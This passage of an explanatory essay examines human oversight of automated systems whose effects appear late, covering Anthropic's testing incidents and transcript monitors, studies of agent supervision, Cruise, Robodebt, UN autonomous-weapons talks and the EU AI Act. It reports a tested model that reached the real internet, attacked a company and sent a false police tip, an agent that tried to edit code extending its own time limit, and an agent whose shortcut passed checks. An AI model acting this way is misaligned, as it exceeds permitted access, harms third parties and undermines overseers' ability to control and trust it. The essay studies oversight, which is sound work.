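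In all four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The testers were also unaware of the connection, so a person reading along might have mistaken an attack on a real company for part of the exercise.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The company used a model because one person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 years of full-time work. But the result therefore depends on how well a model can recognise misconduct by models, and on what it has been told to look for. The false tip, a much milder matter, came to light only on 28 September,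 nearly three weeks after Anthropic had published the results of this search.

The company had also added a live monitor by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. For the incidents it covers, people find out within moments instead of months later. It was not designed for a case like the false tip, because that model was supposed to have internet access and used a public form in the ordinary way.

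After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that new tooling blocked every disclosed case in the company's tests. This check is necessary but weak because, as with the program that sorted wolves from huskies, success on known cases is little evidence that the tooling will block a new form of the behaviour that nobody thought to rule out. Anthropic also acknowledges that training its models to behave well isn't sufficient on its own, at least in the short term. The internet cut-off is cruder than the other measures but more dependable, since it removes the opportunity and doesn't rely on anyone noticing the behaviour.

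### How closely do people watch their agents?

The model that sent the tip had no user who might have stopped it, but most data on supervision come from agents that do have one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.) Even experienced users therefore left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, though many of those turns surely needed no interruption.

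The same study looked at software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the actions these agents took through outside tools, and that only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Both figures are a model's judgements from the records, and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened at the customer's end. The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring, because filling in a web form looks trivial in a log that doesn't show who reads the form. The figures also date from before Anthropic made automatic checks the default in Claude Code, so Claude Code users have probably moved further from approving each step.

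Approval and interruption controls would not have let Anthropic discover in August that one of its models had sent a false statement to the police in July.

### Where the time went

The lags fell in different places in the three cases.

| | Cruise | Robodebt | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the action | Software, following rules set earlier | Software, following a policy set by government | Model, within instructions set earlier |
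| Time from action to effect | None | Days to months | No harm known |
| Who could see it at the time | The woman and people in the street | The people billed | Nobody |
| Time until those in charge knew | Hours | Legal doubts known before launch, complaints within months | 72 days |
| What happened next | Driverless cars halted after about three weeks | Averaging continued for almost three more years | Testing process shut down, police told nine days later |

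Only the first few seconds mattered for the woman under the taxi, so better reporting could not have kept her from being dragged. Quicker reporting could have protected other people, because Cruise's cars stayed on the road with the same fault for three weeks. The false tip is the clearest example of a long reporting lag, and the obvious remedy, a faster search of the records, would have worked.

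Robodebt doesn't fit the scheme of action, effect and reporting lags so neatly, because the harm can continue after all three have ended. Once the people in charge know, they can still delay acting, and in Robodebt this delay was the longest. Control theory does little to explain it, since a thermostat switches on the heating once it registers the cold, whereas people may put off acting because the news is embarrassing. Measures that only speed up information won't shorten this delay, which may do the most damage in large organisations.

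Blame for the harm is also easier to assign in the Australian case. Senior people in the government either knew that the method was legally doubtful or could have found out. That comes close to what tracing requires, and the later investigations had many people to examine. It's harder to name anyone who understood beforehand that a Cruise car might pull over with a person beneath it. It's easier to identify who was responsible for the concealment afterwards, which is what the prosecutors pursued.

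### Other causes

Robodebt was unlawful from the start, so delay and automation do not explain everything that went wrong. The debts would still have been unlawful if ministers had received prompt, accurate reports on every one, or if staff had done the averaging by hand. Staff did calculate some of the debts by hand. Automation mainly made it possible to send so many letters so quickly, with nobody checking each one.

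Concealment played a large part in two of the cases, and in both organisations the people who could have passed on the bad news had reasons not to. Cruise's managers worried about press coverage that blamed their car for a collision that a human driver had started, and the company needed the goodwill of the regulators it failed to inform. Australian officials were defending a scheme whose savings the government had already announced.

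Anthropic's incentives are less clear from outside. It disclosed the incidents itself, and a company that wanted only to avoid embarrassment could have kept quiet about a tip that no detective had seen. But it also decided what to search for, how serious each case was and how much detail to publish. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who called the disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification. The January incident, which surfaced because staff were preparing records for an outside evaluator, supports his point better than the false tip does.

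### Failures that someone found

These reports exist because somebody noticed that something had gone wrong. They leave out the trips, payments and test runs that went well, so they can't show how often automated systems fail. They also can't show that human decisions would have turned out better, and in the San Francisco case a human driver hit the woman first and fled the scene.

Case selection can mislead in other ways. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by evaluators of AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. The difference is more likely due to Anthropic publishing more of what it finds than to its models misbehaving seven times as often. The compilers also say they chose the most interesting cases of cheating from more than 100 in their own evaluations.

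Delays are especially hard to study this way because an incident enters the record only once somebody discovers it. The 72-day and seven-month delays both ended in discovery. Effects that are still hidden aren't in any report, and they may have been hidden for longer. The average delay in known cases will therefore tend to be too short, and nobody can say by how much without looking for the undiscovered cases.

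Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closer to what is needed, because it started from all the records in a large group, not just complaints. Even so, four incidents in 481 million isn't a failure rate for AI agents, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything, and the search counted only serious cases that its filters could detect. To estimate a rate, the company could have people read in full a few thousand transcripts, drawn at random from those in which a model had real internet access. This would also show how many problems the automated search had missed in that sample.

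## What can designers do when outcomes arrive too late to correct?

When people will learn the outcome of a machine's decision too late to correct it, they can make more of the moral decisions beforehand, limit how much the machine does before anyone checks, arrange to find out more about the results, or change which decisions the machine makes. Researchers have proposed many such measures but tested few.

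### Deciding in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt proposes the advance control directive, a military equivalent of the advance care directive, which patients write to tell doctors what treatments to withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves. It would cover machines that people can't follow in real time because the machines act too fast, are too numerous, or do almost nothing for long stretches, like a drone crossing an ocean.

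The commander would first rehearse possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow them. Then they would write a directive stating what the machine may do, what events trigger each action, how much risk the commander accepts and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the matching actions. It would also keep a record that the commander could study once contact resumed and use to improve the next directive.

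This would take a lot of experts' time, although later directives for the same machine could reuse much of the first. The team would also have to consider what happens if the machine does nothing. For example, if an uncrewed vessel on a secret patrol passes a stranded boat, should it help and give away its position?

A care directive carries less weight if the patient signed it based on misleading information. Devitt reasons that, likewise, a commander who knew only some of the facts couldn't be fully responsible for what the machine did.

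Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical care directives, the precedent for this proposal, fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and it is very hard to discuss enough of the possibilities beforehand. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions for which people can plan, and that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind. The first reply is better, because a machine that won't change its mind will keep following an outdated plan when circumstances change. Devitt offers the directive for machines as a proposal, without a trial.

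*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) also describes two team designs that rely on control in advance. In one, the operator gives the machine exact instructions, which requires "anticipatory awareness", the ability to imagine the morally important situations the machine might meet. In the other, the operator gives the machine only a goal, and so must also understand how it will turn the goal into actions.

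Giving a system a goal can be safe, as with satellite navigation. Drivers enter a destination and can roughly predict what will follow, because the roads and traffic rules limit what can happen. But the operator of the fictional drones in the film *Slaughterbots*, which hunt for a particular face, would need to know how they treat bystanders, lookalikes and partly hidden faces. Van Diggelen and colleagues think an operator is unlikely to know all this, so the drones would not be under meaningful human control.

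### When the plan doesn't fit

One objection to all these designs is that nobody can foresee every case. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a drone photographing a village from low altitude. Its operator has chosen a route that avoids sacred buildings. If a funeral procession crosses the route, the instructions don't cover it, and the operator may have lost control without knowing it.

Designers can make missions narrower. The Harpy, a flying munition, searches for a radar with a particular signature and attacks it without further human involvement. It can search for no more than two hours, so its operator doesn't have to predict any further ahead, and its makers didn't design it for cities. Goalkeeper, a naval gun, fires by itself only in open waters and only at fast incoming missiles. Narrow missions make a machine unavailable in many places where it might be useful. The approach also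 fails if circumstances change within the limits, for example if an ambulance parks beside the radar during the Harpy's two-hour search.

Designers could also require the machine to refer unexpected moral decisions to a person, as van Diggelen and colleagues suggest in an earlier chapter. The drone in the example would detect the mourners and request instructions from its operator. This works only if the drone recognises the procession, the radio link holds and the operator has time to answer. But the risk of losing this link is one of the main reasons for giving instructions in advance. The machine therefore needs a safe default, such as turning back, though the stranded boat shows that even doing nothing can cause harm.

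Referring decisions back also takes up the operator's attention. Van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to try a virtual mission with a dog-shaped robot. Several thought meaningful human control was important, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The trial collected opinions on one early design, so it can't show whether advance instructions preserve control better than the alternatives.

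### Limits on exposure

If people can't foresee a mistake, they can still limit how often the machine repeats it by capping the time it runs, the area it covers or the number of decisions it makes between reviews. In the hospital example, where errors took 48 hours to show and only one in twenty ever showed, the software made an average of about 78 wrong decisions before the first one showed, about 58 of them during the 48-hour wait. If the software decided only one case in ten and doctors decided the rest, it would make about 6 errors during the wait and 26 in all.

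The drawback of capping the number of cases is that the software would take about a week, instead of 17 hours, to make the first error that will ever be noticed. Doctors make mistakes too, so the cap benefits patients only if the software has a fault that the doctors don't share.

A cap on the number of decisions can also give false reassurance. Suppose the hospital stops the software after 500 decisions and waits 48 hours before reviewing the results. The software will have made about 10 errors. If only one error in twenty ever becomes visible, there is a 61% chance that the reviewers will see none and may let the software continue. A cap that works well for delayed effects will therefore work poorly for hidden ones unless someone searches for them.

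The machine must also be unable to change its own limits. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an agent that Sakana AI tested for running scientific experiments. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit on running time or spending is therefore safer in a system that the agent has no permission to alter.

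Designers can also make actions reversible. An email program can keep deleted messages for a month, and a software agent can work on a copy of a file. But some actions can't be undone, such as sending a message that someone has already read, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions.

Designers may be able to split an action that can't be undone into stages. For example, a hospital could send patients home on the condition that a nurse phones them the next day, during the delay between the discharge and its effects. The call takes up nurses' time, and it fails if the patient gets worse beforehand or has no symptoms to report yet.

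### Following up a random sample

Phoning every patient may be too expensive, but the hospital could learn a lot from a random sample. The software would randomly mark one case in ten when it makes its decision, before anyone knows the outcome, so that staff can't choose the easy ones. Staff would contact those patients two days later, keep trying the ones who didn't answer, and report what they found to someone with the power to change the discharge rule.

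Without follow-up, 95% of errors go unnoticed. With it, an error goes unnoticed only if it doesn't come to light in the ordinary way and also isn't in the sample. The share that goes unnoticed is therefore

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The share of errors noticed rises from 5% to 14.5%, so the average number of errors up to and including the first one noticed falls from 20 to about 7 (1 ÷ 0.145).

This doesn't shorten the 48-hour wait, during which the software still makes about 58 more errors. The table shows why sampling works best with a cap.

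| Arrangement | Calls per day | Errors up to the first that will be noticed | Further errors during the wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides every case, no follow-up | 0 | 20 | 57.6 | 77.6 |
| Software decides every case, staff follow up 10% | 144 | 6.9 | 57.6 | 64.5 |
| Software decides one case in ten, no follow-up | 0 | 20 | 5.8 | 25.8 |
| Software decides one case in ten, staff follow up all of those | 144 | 1 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

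At ten minutes each, 144 calls would take 24 hours of staff time a day. The same effort achieves far more in the bottom row, so a hospital introducing new software should start with few cases and follow up all of them. As evidence accumulated, it could give the software a larger share of cases and reduce the follow-up.

Sampling also lets the manager estimate how common errors are. In a week when the software decides every case, it makes 10,080 decisions and gets about 202 wrong. Without follow-up, only about 10 of those errors are discovered, so a manager might think the error rate was 0.1%. A week of calls to 1,008 patients would reveal about 20 errors, which correctly suggests a rate of about 2%. Because of chance, the estimate would usually fall between 1% and 3%.

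These figures assume that staff reach every patient in the sample and recognise every error. But the patients who don't answer may be the most ill. Staff also can't learn from a call whether a patient the software admitted would have been fine at home. Likewise, an employer whose software rejects job applicants would have to hire some of them anyway to find out directly whether they would have done well.

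Sampling is also a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affected one decision in 100,000, staff making 144 calls a day would take nearly two years, on average, to find it. Designers need deliberate tests to find faults as rare as Cruise's.

The calculation shows what sampling could do, but a hospital would have to try it to learn how many patients answer and whether managers act on the answers.

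### Logs and complaints

Logs are easy to keep, but reading them can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a team of five software agents which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a record of 7,230 words. Asking an agent to summarise its own reasoning saves time, but the summary may be incomplete or wrong.

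Logs can nevertheless reveal faults that don't show up in the results. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. However, logs don't show what happens to a patient at home.

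People affected by a decision often know about the harm first, so listening to them is one of the easiest ways to discover it. This fails if they don't know that software was involved, can't reach anyone or get no response. The last two problems occurred in Robodebt. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes a formal procedure in which people and software regularly check measures of agreed values, and either can raise a concern. They analyse it together, but a human must approve any change, and they record the reasons.

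Choosing the measures is difficult. In the paper's example, software helps someone negotiate fairly, but a fair result could mean equal shares, shares in proportion to what each side invested, or larger shares for whoever needs more. A system could satisfy one of these measures for years while violating another. The proposal at least gives people an occasion to notice this conflict, but the paper presents a framework and a worked example without testing the proposal on users.

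### Changing who decides

A system has variable autonomy if the share of decisions it makes alone changes with the situation. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, sails itself, but people take over remotely when it needs to avoid a collision. The firefighting robots that Verhagen and colleagues tested handed the more morally sensitive decisions to people.

A hospital could divide decisions between software and doctors by how soon the results appear. Software would decide cases whose results appear the same day, and doctors would decide those whose results take a week. The doctors would still wait a week to learn of a mistake, but because they make fewer decisions an hour than software does, they would repeat it fewer times before then.

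Variable autonomy fails if the person, like the half-attentive driver, isn't ready to take over. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that such a person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

Skills can also fade when people seldom use them. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as machines do more of the work, but must still step in when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who supervise AI agents, training them to notice their own fatigue, and giving them ways to maintain their skills. In a hospital, doctors might regularly decide some cases without the software. Mitchell and colleagues base their advice on older research about automation and do not test it on people supervising agents.

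How people phrase a request also affects how much they leave to the machine. A cook could tell a kitchen robot to chop an onion (task-based delegation), carry out a rehearsed routine for making soup (playbook delegation) or get dinner ready by seven (goal-based delegation). *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023) compared these three forms in a simulated kitchen where the software's abilities were impaired to different degrees. It measured performance, trust, how much control people felt they had and whom they held responsible. Each form had strengths and weaknesses, and none was best overall.

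Assigning each task separately leaves the fewest decisions to the machine, but the person has to be present to assign the next task. Setting a goal lets the person be away for a long time but gives the machine the most freedom. A rehearsed routine seems the most promising option when outcomes arrive late, because people can observe its results many times before they rely on it unsupervised. The kitchen experiment doesn't establish this, since the participants worked alongside the software.

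### Overseeing AI agents in practice

Passi and Singh conclude from their fieldwork that users need four things to oversee an AI agent. They need to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, observe what it is doing in a form they can interpret, control matters such as which files and tools it may use, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they studied, builders concentrated on intervention, partly because adding a button is easier than explaining what an agent has done, but users who can't tell that something is wrong won't know when to press the button.

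When the final outcome is far off, an early sign can partly replace it. In the laboratory, one task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. Because a fly's legs alternate, the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phases, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. He could check this at a glance, long before anyone used the labels.

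This check catches large faults better than small ones. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look right.

The laboratory also debated how much detail to put in an agent's instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to guess at the proper method, while very detailed ones left it much less of the scientific work to do. In one small experiment, detailed instructions slightly improved the agent's performance but made it more expensive to run. Advance control directives would involve the same trade-off on a larger scale.

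For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers put much of their effort into preparation. They listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it, and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. When they spotted a problem partway through, some found that correcting the agent didn't help and that they had to stop it and start again.

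Afterwards, some developers read every line of the code, but many skimmed the changes, assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or accepted the code if it passed the tests. Tests are valuable because they reveal problems that users might otherwise discover months later. But they cover only what someone thought to test, and sometimes the agent writes them.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and most of the group had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. Neither study measured whether any of these practices reduced harm, so the studies are better evidence of how people supervise agents than of which practices work.

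Passi and Singh think supervision shouldn't depend on individual users. They recommend that organisations decide beforehand what counts as an incident, guarantee access to the relevant records, and name the people who may stop an agent, withdraw its passwords or order it to repeat its work. These people also need paid time for the job, or they will have to fit it around their other work.

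## What do laws and international rules require?

Most of the rules that governments have written or proposed for autonomous systems cover what happens before and during a machine's decision. Only a few require anyone to find out what happened afterwards. Without such a requirement, a hospital can choose whether to follow up the patients its software sends home, and an army can choose whether to count the people its weapons kill.

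### The UN draft on weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty among 128 states that restricts particular kinds of weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked under the treaty on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the text would become binding.

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, 2025) requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but doesn't use the word "meaningful". Under this draft, states should limit a weapon's targets, running time, area and number of attacks so that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning while in use, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself. The draft bans using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and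 limit its effects as the laws of war require.

These are forms of control in advance, and they help with delayed effects by shortening the period that people have to predict, as the Harpy's two-hour limit does. The draft also calls for a new legal review when developers significantly change how a weapon finds and attacks targets. The 2018 post on the Red Cross blog left open whether a weapon that learns needs reviewing again, and this provision partly answers that question.

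The draft is less useful after an attack. It requires states to have effective internal ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war, but somebody has to notice an incident first. If a weapon destroys a house in an area that its army never enters, the army may not know there is anything to investigate. The draft also doesn't require investigators to tell the commander who set the weapon's limits or the engineers who wrote its software what they find.

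An earlier version came closer to dealing with hidden effects. It called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were predictable and reliable, and that those responsible for using it could trace and explain them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected when this passage was removed. Similar wording had returned by July 2026, but according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it now applied to how the weapon operates and functions. This is a weaker safeguard, because even a perfect record of a weapon's operation could omit who was inside a building it struck.

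### Fifteen hours of deletions

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

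The group's chair nevertheless called the outcome "a monumental result". According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told states that the adopted measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Without the words "predictable" and "reliable", though, it is harder to tell how good that understanding must be.

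The phrase about control also changed, to "control and human judgment". In March the United States had refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original phrase but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

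The adopted definition of an autonomous weapon may cause more trouble than the word order. It covers weapons and other components "operating together" that can find and attack a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, one component may spot a target, another confirm it and another attack it, and that these roles may change with the circumstances. People may then be unable to say in advance which components make up the weapon. The tracing condition requires someone to understand the system, which is difficult if its parts differ from one attack to the next. Investigators may also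 struggle to work out which parts were involved in an attack that went wrong.

### What the Review Conference decided

In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' text, but they did not agree to negotiate a new treaty. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument, and states will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains.

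Decisions needed consensus, so any state could block one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the final night, states were still considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions.

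Russia argues that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

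Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful human control over it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had described even the weakened September report as a sufficient basis for negotiations. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

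The Red Cross regretted the outcome and wants two rules that the experts' draft left out. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, partly because of delay. Soldiers may use a civilian bus for a day, which can make it a lawful target, but by the time the weapon strikes, the bus may be carrying civilians again. A tank is much less likely to change in this way.

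This proposal deals with the action lag more directly than any other in Geneva, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what will happen between the instruction and the attack. Some risks remain, since an ambulance could still park beside a targeted radar. The proposal would also rule out attacks that are lawful today, which helps explain why states that consider existing law sufficient would resist it.

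### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

A US Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper explained that the right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. "Judgment" means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with proper care and in accordance with the law. It doesn't require them to steer the weapon or approve each shot. Wood's commander, who restricts an anti-tank weapon to an area without farms and then can't recall it, could meet this standard.

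The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Developers must test the weapon against realistic, adaptive enemies, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

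The directive relies on testing and limits set beforehand to address delayed effects, much as the UN draft does. Its provisions for learning from real attacks are less extensive. American law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, but a list of approved weapons wouldn't show how many people they killed by mistake.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua story based on the Washington Post's reporting. By late September the government had not published a new version, and in mid-November Al-Monitor's *A moral red line* (2026) still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American position. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those that American diplomats helped to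 remove from the UN text. The revision will show whether the government opposes such provisions only in international agreements or also in its own policy.

### The EU's rules for civil systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or sorts emergency patients. The hospital's discharge software would very likely count as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

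| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained people with authority to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

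Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements would help a doctor who thinks a patient looks too ill to go home, but not if the patient looks well on Wednesday and gets worse on Friday.

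Article 26 also requires a hospital to tell the provider and the authorities, and to suspend its use of the software, if it has reason to think that the software poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That minimum is short for effects that take a long time to appear. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had any from the incident to search.

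Article 72 of the EU AI Act does the most to uncover hidden effects, because it requires providers to collect data "actively and systematically" rather than wait for complaints. But the Act lets providers match their monitoring to the risk and doesn't specify which outcomes to measure. A provider of triage software that analysed only the hospital's bed display might miss patients who got worse at home. Regulators could prevent this by requiring such providers to arrange follow-up of a random sample of discharged patients.

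### When the clock starts

A serious incident under Article 73 is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report it as soon as it has established that the system probably played a part, and within a fixed limit in any case:

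- Within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.
- Within 10 days for a death.
- Within 15 days for other serious incidents.

These limits run from when someone becomes aware of the incident, and not from when it happens. Suppose the man whom the software sent home on Wednesday dies at the other hospital, and the first hospital learns of it the following Tuesday, six days after the discharge. The provider then has up to ten more days to report it. If nobody intervened in those 16 days, the software, at 1.2 errors an hour, would make about 460 more. If the other hospital never passed on the news, the clock would never start. (Where software also counts as a medical device, most incident reports fall under the EU's medical device rules instead.)

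The false police tip was not a serious incident under the Act, but it shows how little such a deadline can achieve alone. Anthropic would have easily met a 15-day limit, even though the police didn't hear about the tip until 81 days after the model sent it.

When a reporting deadline starts only once a provider becomes aware of an incident, providers can benefit from not looking. A provider that searches thoroughly will find more incidents and have to report them, which makes its product look less safe than a careless competitor's. Articles 72 and 73 are therefore both needed, because the duty to collect data limits how long a provider can remain unaware.

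Reporting also works better for dramatic accidents than for harm spread thinly over many people. If software raises the number of patients who get worse at home from 3 in 100 to 4 in 100, each case will look like an ordinary illness, and only a comparison of large groups would reveal the increase.

### Postponed duties

Under the AI Act, these duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, so in practice they won't take effect until the classification rules do. Under that timetable, a European hospital can still use triage software without meeting any of these requirements. Systems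 already on the market when the duties begin can be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design or public authorities use them.

### Do oversight rules expect too much?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, thinks that rules like Article 14 are based on a mistaken belief that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies, all of them based on this belief. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule software, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green reviews evidence that people mostly can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that they often defer to bad advice and overrule good advice.

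Green thinks that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because having an official check its output seems to make it safe. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, and the agency and the software company are more likely to escape it. In the hospital experiment, people blamed a nurse about as much when she was on the loop as when she was in the loop, which suggests that the public might also blame the official.

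The AI Act's approach to automation bias illustrates Green's concern. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, just as Kahneman remained confident in his own predictions despite the statistics.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people's ability to oversee a machine can be improved. Hossain and colleagues changed what the screen showed volunteers, which more than halved the share of unsafe requests they approved. Organisations can also test their reviewers with planted errors, as Anthropic did. On this view, the law should require oversight to pass a test, and regulators can base that requirement on Article 14, which demands that people can oversee a system "effectively".

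Green would accept much of this reply. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports their proposed human oversight. The public should then be able to review and approve the decision. Green and defenders of oversight still disagree about what should happen if the overseers fail. Defenders will want to improve the screen and test again, while Green would not let the agency use the software until it provides good evidence. His position seems right for decisions that can ruin someone's life, such as stopping their benefits, but it would be excessive for a program that sorts an office's mail.

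Testing overseers is also harder when outcomes are delayed. When researchers plant a command to delete files, they know at once that a reviewer should block it. But a hospital can't test whether doctors overrule discharge software at the right times until it learns which patients got worse at home. A rule that requires effective oversight therefore can't be enforced in such cases unless another rule requires outcomes to be reported.

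### Governing the decision or the outcome

Rules about the moment of decision are popular partly because they are easy to check. An inspector can quickly see whether a system has a stop button and whether its operators have been trained. These rules can also prevent harm, whereas a report comes only after someone has been harmed. These rules are the only useful kind for decisions that people make once and for accidents that are over within seconds, like the one in San Francisco.

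Rules about outcomes are better suited to machines that make the same kind of decision thousands of times. They can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and they don't depend on an overseer staying alert. But they cost more, they require data about people who may not want to be followed up, and companies can undermine them by leaving out information, as Cruise did in its crash reports. These rules therefore also need someone who can check the reports against other evidence.

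Neither kind of rule in the AI Act would have applied to Robodebt, though the lack of AI did not help the people it billed. The Act covers the use of AI to reclaim welfare benefits, but it isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, as Robodebt's averaging did.

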